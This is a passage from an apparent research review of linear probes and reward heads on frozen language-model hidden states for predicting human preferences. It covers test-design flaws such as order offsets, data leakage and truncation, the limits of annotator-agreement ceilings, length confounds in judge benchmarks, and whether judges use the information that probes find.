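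The first control is to score every pair in both orders. In the original test, the preferred reply always came first, and a positive score counted as correct because it meant that the network favoured the first reply. But the scores included a constant offset of about +1.26 in favour of whichever reply came first. Suppose the network favours the rejected reply by 0.5. With the preferred reply first, the score is 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76, which still counts as correct. With the rejected reply first, the score is 1.26 + 0.5 = 1.76. The second score is higher, which shows that the network ranks the pair wrongly.

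When Kirin reran the test, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Accuracy was 64.7% when a pair counted as correct only if the preferred reply won on average over both orders. The same correction removed a supposed finding about training.

| Pass through the training data | Version 1 accuracy | Accuracy over both orders | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
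| 2 | 95.2% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.2% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 62.4% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The ability to rank replies barely changed between passes, and the reported accuracy rose and fell with the offset. Version 1 described this as a peak at the second pass followed by overfitting. It checked for order effects by correlating pairs' scores in the two orders. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.97, close to the ideal of −1, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this check could not detect the offset. A head that scores each reply separately has no order effects.

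The second control is to split the data by pair. For the linear probe on differences, Kirin had turned each pair into two rows, the difference vector $\Delta$ and its mirror image $-\Delta$, then split the rows at random between the training and test sets. Many test rows therefore had their mirror image in the training set. A linear probe that gives $\Delta$ a score of +2 gives $-\Delta$ a score of −2, so if it has fitted a training row, it also gets that row's mirror image right in the test set. With 2,048 features and only 1,000 pairs, the probe could fit nearly all the pairs whatever their labels, so a high score on this test is little evidence that it learned anything about preference.

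The same mistake lowered the single-reply probe's accuracy. For 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the same pair, which had the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe learned features of particular conversations and tended to give these test replies their partners' labels, which were always wrong. This explains the 21.75% accuracy that version 1 had presented as a key finding. After Kirin split the data by pair, the difference probe fell to 56.5% and the single-reply probe rose to about 54%.

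The third control is to keep the end of the conversation when shortening it. The 56.5% was too low mainly because this wasn't done. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, but Kirin's software shortened long conversations by cutting off the end. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, this removed everything that differed. Another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe scored both texts the same in all 649 pairs, and the scoring rule counted each tie as an error. Giving these ties half credit raises the accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Cutting from the beginning instead also gives 60.6% with the states from all four loops, or 61.5% with those from the last loop alone.

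An outside reviewer found another problem in a draft of version 3. Three of the four linear fits had stopped before converging, so the results depended on the number of processor threads. Kirin then ran them to convergence. Since the training problem is convex, the optimizer can't explain what remains.

### Why a probe on differences is a per-reply scorer

Even if the 84.5% figure had been correct, it could not have shown that the model stores preference as a comparison, because a linear probe on differences is an ordinary linear reward head. Its output, $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, each computed independently of the other.

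The contrast in version 1 arose partly because one probe ranked two replies to the same conversation, while the other classified a single reply as chosen or rejected. Suppose a probe gives the chosen and rejected replies scores of 2.1 and 1.8 in one conversation, and −0.4 and −0.9 in another. It ranks both pairs correctly. But if it labels every reply with a positive score as chosen and the rest as rejected, it gets only two of the four right, because the scores differ more between conversations than within them.

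Kirin's corrected results show the same pattern. With states from the last loop, the probe for single replies labels only 54.9% of them correctly, but when it is used to rank pairs, it comes within 0.7 points of the probe trained on differences. That gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

To detect information that exists only in the comparison between two replies, a probe must be able to compute something other than the difference between their separate scores. The network that reads both replies can do this, but its 0.7-point advantage was unresolved. Even a clear advantage would show only that comparisons are easier to use for a network of that size, because a larger network that scores each reply separately might do as well.

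### Other models and datasets

A looped transformer is an unusual choice, so it matters whether ordinary models give similar results. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The probes scored each reply separately, and the reply with the higher score was the predicted choice.

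| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 58–62% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60–63% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 75–80% |

The HH-RLHF results are close to Kirin's, which suggests that about 60% is typical of linear probes on small models rather than a result of looping. On OpenAssistant replies, which volunteers ranked, the probes reached 65–69% across seven languages. Preference training before probing usually changed the results by less than three points.

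Galatolo and Beloucif score replies separately, so their probes need no control for order. They don't say whether they kept both replies in a pair together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the leak is unlikely to explain results above chance, because evidence from Kirin's single-reply probe suggests that this kind of leak lowers accuracy. Galatolo and Beloucif set no length limit for HH-RLHF in their later training runs, so truncation is unlikely to be a problem either.

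The higher accuracy on Nectar probably reflects the dataset more than human preference. An AI model supplied the labels, and the probe's errors there involved replies of clearly different lengths, which suggests that the probe was using length. Memorized labels are a less likely explanation, because accuracy was 78.3% with Llama 2, which was released four months before Nectar.

The paper also reports an effect size (Cohen's d) of at least 2.63 for the distance between the average chosen and rejected states in every setting. If two bell-shaped groups were that far apart along one direction, a single threshold would classify about 90% of replies correctly. The probes do much worse, so pairwise accuracy is the better measure of what a head can use.

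Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports that the layer probed affects which signals a linear head extracts from vision-language models.

#### Using a probe as an annotator

Galatolo and Beloucif train a probe on 500 labelled pairs, use it to label up to 50,000 more, and then train a policy on those new labels. At 60% accuracy, about 20,000 of 50,000 labels would be wrong. On HH-RLHF with DPO, the resulting policies still beat policies trained directly on the 500 human labels for four of five models. The advantage disappeared once the competing policy had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

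These win rates are weak evidence about human preference, because a language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, judged nearly all the contests. In the paper's test of the similarly sized Qwen 3 14B on HH-RLHF pairs, the model agreed with the human labels only 47.2% of the time.

The paper's most impressive result comes from a small test with human judges. A Llama policy trained on probe labels with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting, won 76.2% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels. A win under IPO is poor evidence that the probe's labels are good, because better labels do not reliably produce better policies in this set-up. On both UltraFeedback and Nectar, IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on probe labels for all five models.

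#### Much higher numbers on UltraFeedback

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, report far more accurate linear probes. They used 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and the hidden state at the final token, and chose the best layer for each model. Before any further preference training, accuracy was 76.6% for SmolLM3-3B, 84.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 89.0% for Qwen3-4B. Galatolo and Beloucif got only 60–62% on UltraFeedback with Llama 3.2 3B, and Razin and colleagues' fully fine-tuned reward models averaged about 75% on the same dataset.

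More training data may account for some of the difference, since Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 pairs. But Sinha and colleagues also turned each pair into $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, and then used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the rows and tests on the rest. They don't say that they kept the two rows of a pair together. If they assigned rows at random, about 80% of test rows had their mirror image in training. A probe that is right on 95% of the pairs it has trained on and 65% of new ones would then appear to have an accuracy of

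$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 65\% = 89\%.$$

This shows that a much weaker probe could have produced the reported numbers, but it doesn't prove that a leak occurred. Choosing the best layer by its held-out accuracy adds a smaller upward bias. The paper also reports a limit of 1,024 tokens but doesn't specify whether longer texts lost their beginning or their end.

Probes on models trained with KTO, another relative of DPO, reached 92.2–97.0% accuracy. Those models had also trained on UltraFeedback, and the paper doesn't say whether the probing pairs were kept out of their training data, so the high accuracy might partly reflect labels the models had already learned. Since GPT-4 labelled the data, none of these results directly measures agreement with people.

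### What noisy labels imply

People disagree about which reply is better, so an accuracy of about 60% is not as poor as it sounds. Galatolo and Beloucif cite agreement of about 63% between HH-RLHF annotators and conclude that their probe is close to the highest accuracy possible. The agreement rate doesn't support that conclusion, for two reasons.

First, the 63% is the rate at which Anthropic researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 320 pairs, as reported by Bai and colleagues. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF has to predict the crowdworkers' choices, and crowdworkers may agree with one another more than they agree with researchers. Bai and colleagues' own preference model matched the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did, so their paper already reports a model above the supposed ceiling.

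Second, agreement between annotators isn't a ceiling on a probe's accuracy, even when the annotators come from the same group. Suppose a share $m$ of annotators prefers the more popular of two replies. Two random annotators agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, while a perfect predictor, which always names the more popular reply, matches a random annotator with probability $m$. If $m$ is 75.5% for every pair of replies, annotators agree 63% of the time, but the perfect predictor is right 75.5% of the time. The predictor does better because only the annotator's choice is noisy in its comparison, while both choices are noisy when two annotators are compared.

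The ceiling would be 63% only in an extreme case, in which annotators are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In general, with $u = 2m - 1$ and averages taken over pairs,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + \overline{u^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + \overline{u}}{2}.$$

Since $u$ lies between 0 and 1, its average ranges from $\overline{u^2}$ to $\sqrt{\overline{u^2}}$. If agreement is 63%, the ceiling can therefore be from 63% to 75.5%. Real data probably fall between these extremes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, for example, simulates annotators who make more mistakes when two replies are similar in quality.

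Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed the general point with simulations. They trained a classifier on labels from two noisy annotators. Its agreement with the annotators averaged an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.67, higher than the 0.58 between the annotators themselves. A classifier can lose this advantage when it lacks information the annotators use, which could well happen to a head on frozen features. Agreement between annotators also correlated with model performance, so low agreement is a good reason to expect lower accuracy.

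The same formulas could have shown that the 95.2% was suspect. Version 1 of Kirin's paper reported annotator disagreement of 25–30%, which implies a ceiling of at most about 85%. This limit applies to any predictor that doesn't see the labels, although the paper argued that a network could exceed it by seeing both replies. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) sensibly recommends treating a score above the estimated ceiling as a sign of leakage, a mismatch in the test procedure or a ceiling set too low.

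How often annotators agree depends on who they are and what they are asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the annotators who labelled the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.7% agreement when crowdworkers gave one overall preference, but 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the disagreement that looks like noise therefore comes from uncertainty about what the question means.

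*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately reversed some training labels and found that reward model accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. If the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels, the labels still favour the better reply on average, though less strongly.

Errors in the test labels directly lower a probe's measured accuracy. If each HH-RLHF label had a 75.5% chance of matching the majority view, a probe that matched the majority in 73% of pairs would score only about 62%. The linear probe may therefore predict the majority view better than its score suggests. How much better is unknown, because researchers can observe how often annotators agree but not how often they are right, as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out.

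Score gaps also do not reliably show which labels are doubtful. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give similar gaps to pairs that annotators disagree on and pairs that they agree on. Galatolo and Beloucif got only slightly more accurate labels when they discarded the pairs on which their probes were least confident.

### Human preferences and the model's own

Some probes predict a language model's own preferences rather than people's. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose which of two tasks to carry out. From many such choices they estimated how strongly each model favours each task, then trained a linear probe to predict this value from the hidden state at the end of the task description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.87 for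 Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

These results are much stronger than any well-controlled probe of human choices has achieved, but predicting a model's own choices is not comparable to predicting a person's. A model computes its choice from its hidden states, so those states must contain whatever determines it, but they may not contain what determines a crowdworker's choice. Gilg and colleagues also showed that the direction they found affects behaviour. They could move the probability that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99% by adding the direction to the hidden states for one task and subtracting it from those for the other.

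The network learned from human labels and was tested against human labels, so its 95.2% score could not measure what the model itself prefers. Version 1 of Kirin's paper nevertheless described the score as consistency with the model's own values.

The two kinds of preference may still overlap. If the model's own evaluation of a reply usually matches what people like, a head trained on human labels could rely partly on that evaluation. The resulting reward would be fragile, because the evaluation depends on context. Under Gemma's default persona, Gilg and colleagues' probe scored harmful replies 4.52 points below harmless ones on average. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the same probe scored the harmful replies 1.15 points higher.

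## How well probes predict human choices when the model compares two replies

A frozen language model can also compare two replies directly. The researcher puts the prompt and both replies into one text, asks which reply is better, and trains a probe on the hidden state at the point where the model would answer. The model has already processed the two replies together by that point, so the probe may be reading a comparison the model has already made. The model's own answer is a natural baseline, because the probe is only worth training if it predicts human choices better than that answer does.

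When a model compares two replies, probes often predict human choices better than the model's own verdict does, sometimes by a wide margin. But the widest margins come from benchmarks where reply length alone is nearly enough to predict the label. On everyday conversations from HH-RLHF, these probes do no better than probes that read one reply at a time.

### Why a comparison is not yet a reward

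A reward head computes $r(x, y)$ from a prompt and one reply, but a probe on a judge computes $f(x, y_1, y_2)$ from the prompt and two replies. To use $f$ to score a policy's reply in reinforcement learning, someone has to choose a second reply to compare it with, and the score would depend on that choice.

Best-of-N sampling is possible with pairwise comparisons but takes much more computation. To choose among 64 replies, a reward head needs 64 passes through the model, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 4,032. The comparisons may also form a cycle, leaving no reply that beats all the others. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives order effects and cycles as reasons pairwise judging extends poorly to ranking many replies.

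Comparisons can still produce scores. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects about 30 judgments per option, shows the judge each pair in both orders, and discards pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the wins and losses. This gives each option in the set a score, but scoring a new reply requires a new round of comparisons. A developer could train an ordinary reward head on these scores, but it would have to predict them from the hidden state of a single reply.

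### Probing the judge's answer

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, write out both possible answers for the judge. One copy of the text ends by stating that Choice 1 is better, and the other ends with Choice 2. They take the hidden state at the last token of each copy and subtract the average state for that ending, which removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves. Calling the results $\tilde\phi_1$ and $\tilde\phi_2$, the probe is

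$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\tilde\phi_1 - \tilde\phi_2)\big).$$

This looks like a linear reward head trained on difference vectors, but both hidden states come from texts that contain both replies, so $w \cdot \tilde\phi_1$ is not a score for the first reply alone.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to multi-turn questions, these probes predicted the majority choice of a human panel with an F1 score of roughly 0.8, better than the same models did when asked for a verdict. The pairs were split at random into training and test halves, so pairs of replies to the same question may be in both.

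A version that uses no human labels did about as well. It uses the direction along which the differences $\tilde\phi_1 - \tilde\phi_2$ vary most. This probably works because the two copies differ most in whether the stated answer agrees with the model's own evaluation, and because this evaluation usually matches the panel's. The models had all been through post-training that typically includes learning from human preferences, which makes the result less surprising.

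The directions learned without labels were also very similar across datasets. Maiya and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B probes from six datasets on text quality and common sense. Most of the unlabelled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in magnitude, while the labelled ones were nearly unrelated. Labels usually improved accuracy on their own dataset but made transfer worse. When trained on one set of news summaries and tested on another, the labelled probe had an F1 score of 0.63 and the unlabelled one 0.77. Training on human labels apparently made the probe rely more on features specific to each dataset.

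### Fifty judges and eight benchmarks

The largest study of this kind, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), tested 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families on eight benchmarks. It used two kinds of probe, both small logistic regressions that average over both orders of the two replies.

The logit-lens probe applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix to the hidden state of every layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives one number per layer for how strongly the layer favours one verdict, and the probe learns a weight for each number. For a model with 40 layers, the probe has 41 parameters. The residual-stream probe uses the hidden states themselves, also called the residual stream, compressed to 48 numbers.

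The adversarial part of LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark, deliberately pairs a good reply with a worse one that looks better. Averaged over both orders of the replies, the judges' verdicts matched the human label in only 45.6% of these pairs, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part. On the adversarial pairs, the logit-lens probe reached 75.8% and the residual-stream probe 84.6%.

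The verdicts are worse than chance, but reversing all of them would give only 54.4% accuracy, which is too low to explain the probe's result. Length is a more plausible explanation, because always choosing the shorter reply gives 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore retrained the probes after regressing out nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. Accuracy fell to 68.6% for the residual-stream probe and 61.0% for the logit-lens probe, compared with 50.7% and 50.0% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

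This control lowers the residual-stream probe's accuracy from 84.6% to 68.6%, removing just under half of its advantage over chance. It can't remove unmeasured cues, and it also removes any real sign of quality that correlates with length. Still, 68.6% is the better estimate of how much information the hidden states contain about the content of these replies.

Results vary a great deal across the other benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy over the 50 judges. Its first column of figures shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length.

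| Benchmark | Length only | Raw verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Logit-lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
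| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Mean | 66% | 57.7% | 62.5% | 69.4% | 72.1% |

The logit-lens probe beats the raw verdict on every benchmark, by 11.7 points on average. The average gain is positive in all 21 model families, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual models. But the raw verdict is a weak baseline because it includes the judges' bias toward one position. Averaging the verdict over both orders of the replies cancels this bias without labels or access to hidden states, and this alone accounts for about a third of the residual-stream probe's total gain.

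Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a more extreme case of the same problem in a logic task. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, so it was right exactly half the time. But its output probabilities ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well. Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no", which required fitting only one number, raised accuracy to 81%, so much of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the output.

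The residual-stream probe beats the order-averaged verdict by 39 points on LLMBar and 22 on RewardBench 2. Its gain on the other six benchmarks averages about two and a half points. It gains 1.5 points on Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and 0.3 on JudgeBench, but does 2.7 points worse on HH-RLHF.

On HH-RLHF, linear probes that read one reply at a time reached about 60% in the work of Kirin and of Galatolo and Beloucif, compared with 55.5% here with both replies shown. The models, probes and amounts of training data all differ, so the gap is not evidence that showing the model both replies lowers accuracy. But Kirin's controlled comparison found that it helped by only 0.7 points, and these results don't suggest a larger benefit on HH-RLHF.

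The best result on ordinary chat is the residual-stream probe's 75.6% accuracy on MT-Bench. This is well above the 64.6% agreement between human raters that Mukherjee and Sitaram report, which is possible because a probe can match raters more often than they match each other. At that agreement rate, the best possible accuracy is between 64.6% and 77%, so the probe would be close to the limit. Maiya and colleagues instead quote 80% agreement on MT-Bench, which would put the limit between 80% and 89%. The remaining room for improvement therefore depends on which agreement rate suits the labels in use.

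### How much of the gain is length

Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy of the length-only classifier the surface-confound score. They compute it by cross-validation on a small labelled sample and propose using it to decide whether to train a probe. Across the eight benchmarks, the score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the logit-lens probe's gain over the raw verdict. The correlation is the same when the baseline is the order-averaged verdict. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading the hidden states when the score is above about 0.75.

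Their explanation is that surface cues mislead the model when it gives its verdict, while better information remains in the hidden states. The same correlation could also arise because the probe learned to use length. The probe trains on labels from the benchmark it is tested on, and where length predicts those labels, the probe can easily learn to use it. A high score would then go with a large gain even if the probe found nothing else.

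Both explanations are probably partly right. The LLMBar results support the first, since probes keep some accuracy after surface features are removed. The RewardBench 2 results seem to fit the second better, because the nine surface features alone predict the label 98% of the time, and once these are removed, a probe beats its shuffled-label control by only 8.6 points.

The length-only classifier is also more accurate than the logit-lens probe on both RewardBench 2 (96% vs. 84.0%) and LLMBar (80% vs. 75.8%). The residual-stream probe is more accurate than the length-only classifier on LLMBar but less accurate on RewardBench 2. The length-only classifier would do poorly elsewhere, and its accuracy on JudgeBench is 52%.

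The probes' poor transfer between benchmarks also suggests that they learn local cues. A probe trained on LLMBar dropped 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2. Pooling several datasets improved results on a held-out dataset by only 3 points. Transfer between judges was somewhat better on LLMBar, where a probe trained on the other 49 judges beat a new judge's verdict by about 8 points. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, it did slightly worse than the verdict.

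The 0.90 correlation is based on eight benchmarks. A second run with a different random seed gave 0.95, but it used the same benchmarks, so it shows that the measurements are stable but doesn't test whether the rule holds for new data. A high score is as much a reason for caution as for building a reward head, because the head may learn to reward length.

### Scoring one answer at a time

If the trouble comes from surface differences between two replies, probes on the hidden states should have no advantage over the judge's own scores when it rates a single answer against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this prediction on Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of answers in Indian languages, using 80 human scores from each. The prediction held, but the test was weak because neither method's scores correlated much with the human scores. The correlations were −0.006 on Samiksha and 0.013 on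 Pariksha for the judges' own scores, and 0.017 and −0.053 for the probes.

Nothing predicted the human scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether hidden states predict them better than outputs do. With 80 scores, a single judge's correlation has a standard error of about 0.11. The reasoning behind the prediction is also incomplete, since a judge could give long answers higher scores even when it reads them one at a time.

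Other single-answer experiments do find an advantage. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, ask a judge to rate a reply and then compute what each layer would have answered, using the model's own unembedding matrix. For every possible rating $s$, they combine the layers' raw outputs $z_l(s)$ with one weight per layer, turn the totals into probabilities, and take the average rating:

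$$P(s) = \frac{e^{\sum_l w_l z_l(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\sum_l w_l z_l(s')}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_s s\,P(s).$$

This method is close to a single-answer version of the logit-lens probe. Lai and colleagues keep the language model frozen and fit the layer weights once per model on a small set of human ratings. They compared the method with taking either the most likely rating or the average rating from the final layer alone. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, averaged over three benchmarks and over prompts with and without written reasoning.

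| Judge | Most likely rating | Average rating, final layer | All layers, equal weights | All layers, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

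Fitted weights beat the final layer's average rating for all six judges, though only by 0.01 for Mistral Small. Equal weights, which need no labels, do almost as well for most judges, but they do worse than the final layer for InternLM3. The layers that agree best with people are usually the middle to upper ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that the final layer loses some of the evaluation because it is used to predict the next token.

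Probes trained directly on human ratings can help too. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), two 27-billion-parameter judges rated news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Linear probes on the full hidden state agreed with experts better than the judge's own score did in seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion.

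The gap between the probe and Gemma 3's scores was largest for fluency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the probe scored 0.58 and Gemma 3 scored −0.42. The rubric may explain part of this, because it told the judge to mark down formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. The probe may also have had an advantage if training and test summaries shared a source article or summarizer, although Haldar and colleagues found that surface statistics predicted little.

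Some of the probes' advantage in these experiments comes from avoiding coarse ratings. Girrbach and colleagues asked 12 judges to rate replies from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. Llama 3 70B rated the reply GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and equal or higher in 92.6%, so it tied on over 40%. A continuous score from either a probe or the output probabilities breaks such ties. Probes helped most for judges whose output probabilities were poorly calibrated.

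Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile these results with their own by proposing that hidden states help whenever the error enters at the output stage. Surface cues are one source of such errors, and poor calibration is another. That seems right, but then the surface-confound score will miss cases where a probe would help. The single-answer methods matter more for reward modelling than would be expected from their modest gains, because they score each reply on its own, and those scores can serve as rewards without a second reply to compare against.

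### Spending the same labels on fine-tuning

The comparisons so far favour the probe because it trains on human labels, which a judge's verdict doesn't use. Mukherjee and Sitaram also gave the same labels to other methods. With 256 labels, the logit-lens probe averaged 68.2% over six judges and four benchmarks. A prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position averaged 61.7%, and a majority vote over five sampled verdicts averaged 58.1%. The probe's whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, and it did slightly worse than these simpler methods on Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench.

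Two further tests trained the judge itself to give better verdicts.

| Test | Labels | Original judge | Logit-lens probe | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one judge with 24 billion parameters | 3,349 | 70.0% | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| LoRA, four judges on three benchmarks | 256 | 55.0% | 63.4% | 72.4% |

In the first test, full fine-tuning made the judge less accurate overall because its accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the remaining pairs, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.5%, while the probe reached 78.1%. The researchers used default settings without searching for better ones, and they don't claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning.

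The second test suggests this caution is justified. LoRA beat the probe by nine points with far fewer labels. On LLMBar, the probe scored 77.4% and LoRA 88.1%. On safety comparisons, the probe scored 59.2%, below both the original judge's 66.7% and LoRA's 75.3%. The judges and benchmarks differ between the two tests, but if LoRA can gain this much from 256 labels, full fine-tuning with 3,349 probably failed more because of the training recipe than because of fine-tuning in general.

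Maiya and colleagues report the opposite ranking. With 5,000 labels, their probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning of Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The probes' advantage was large for judgments of text quality and smaller for judgments of common sense. The team trained for one epoch and expects fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

Neither paper settles which method makes better use of labels. Both papers fine-tuned their judges to give a verdict in words, which is a different task from training a reward model with a head. Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the weaker of their two probes in their tests, so their results may understate what frozen features can do.

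#### Training a policy on the probe's labels

The same probe can label data for training a policy. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the judge's verdict, the probe and the original human labels to make three sets of labelled pairs. They trained small policies on each set with DPO, then measured accuracy on held-out human labels.

| Source of pairs | Policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
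|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 1.5 billion | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar | 3 billion | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, first judge | 1.5 billion | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, second judge | 1.5 billion | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, first judge | 3 billion | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, the probe's labels recovered about 90% of the difference between verdict labels and human labels for the smaller policy, a large effect even with only 80 test pairs. On RewardBench 2, the gains were between one and three points, and a repeat of the last row showed no difference.

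These figures measure how well the trained policy agrees with held-out labels, so they don't show that it writes better replies. Since length predicts the label so well on both benchmarks, a policy could score well by learning whether the preferred reply is usually the longer or the shorter one.

### Decodable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse when a probe predicts human labels better than the judge's verdict does. The first is that the information is decodable, meaning a probe can predict the human label from the hidden states. The second is that a hidden state is causally influential, meaning that changing it changes the verdict. The third is that the judge uses the information, meaning it forms its verdict from the same direction that the probe reads. Their experiments support the first two claims and leave the third open.

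To test how hidden states influence the verdict, researchers ran 41 judges on the same pair of replies in both orders and copied the hidden state at one layer from one run into the other. The verdict typically began to flip when the copied state came from about 58% of the way through the network. A logit lens could not decode the final verdict until about 91%. So the middle layers already hold information that settles the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding matrix cannot yet decode.

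The same method located some of the judges' biases. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a direction associated with length eliminated the bias toward long replies and slightly reversed it. Yet agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing a bias evidently did not make the judge rely on better reasons.

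These results do not show that the verdict depends on the direction the probe reads. If it did, a probe's gain might differ for judges whose verdicts respond to earlier layers, but the correlation between the gain and this response was only 0.06. This is weak evidence against such a dependence, since the two could be unrelated for other reasons.

Maiya and colleagues ran a more direct test. For a hidden state $x$ and a probe direction $p$, they replaced $x$ with

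$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p,$$

which leaves a state whose dot product with $p$ is zero. They did this at every layer for the last token of the judging prompt, so that the model could not carry information along that direction there. The verdicts on MT-Bench hardly changed, with F1 scores moving by between −0.01 and +0.03 across five models. The judge didn't need the direction that predicted human choices so well.

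This is evidence that the model does not use what the probes find, but it has two gaps. Several different directions can probably separate the same replies, and the test removes only one. The probes also came from the token that states an answer, while the verdict comes from the token before it, so the probes may reflect the model's evaluation of an answer it has already stated. Maiya and colleagues raise both possibilities.

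To predict human choices, a reward head only needs information it can decode from the model's representations, even if the model would not have used that information itself. Whether the model would have used it does matter for claims about the model's own preferences, such as the one in the first version of Kirin's paper.

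## How the training comparisons decide what the head rewards

When the features are fixed, the training comparisons largely decide what a reward head learns. A developer can make these comparisons without a judge by damaging good pieces of text, then train the head to prefer the originals. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues did this with photo captions, varying the damage while keeping the features the same. Two of their heads had nearly the same benchmark accuracy but differed clearly in how well they detected false statements. The head that was best at choosing among a model's own captions was one of the least accurate on a benchmark.

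### A reward from edited captions

Li and colleagues used frozen Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text and have 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model processes a photo, a prompt and a caption, and the head scores the average of the caption tokens' hidden states at one layer. On the smallest model, the head has 2,048 weights.

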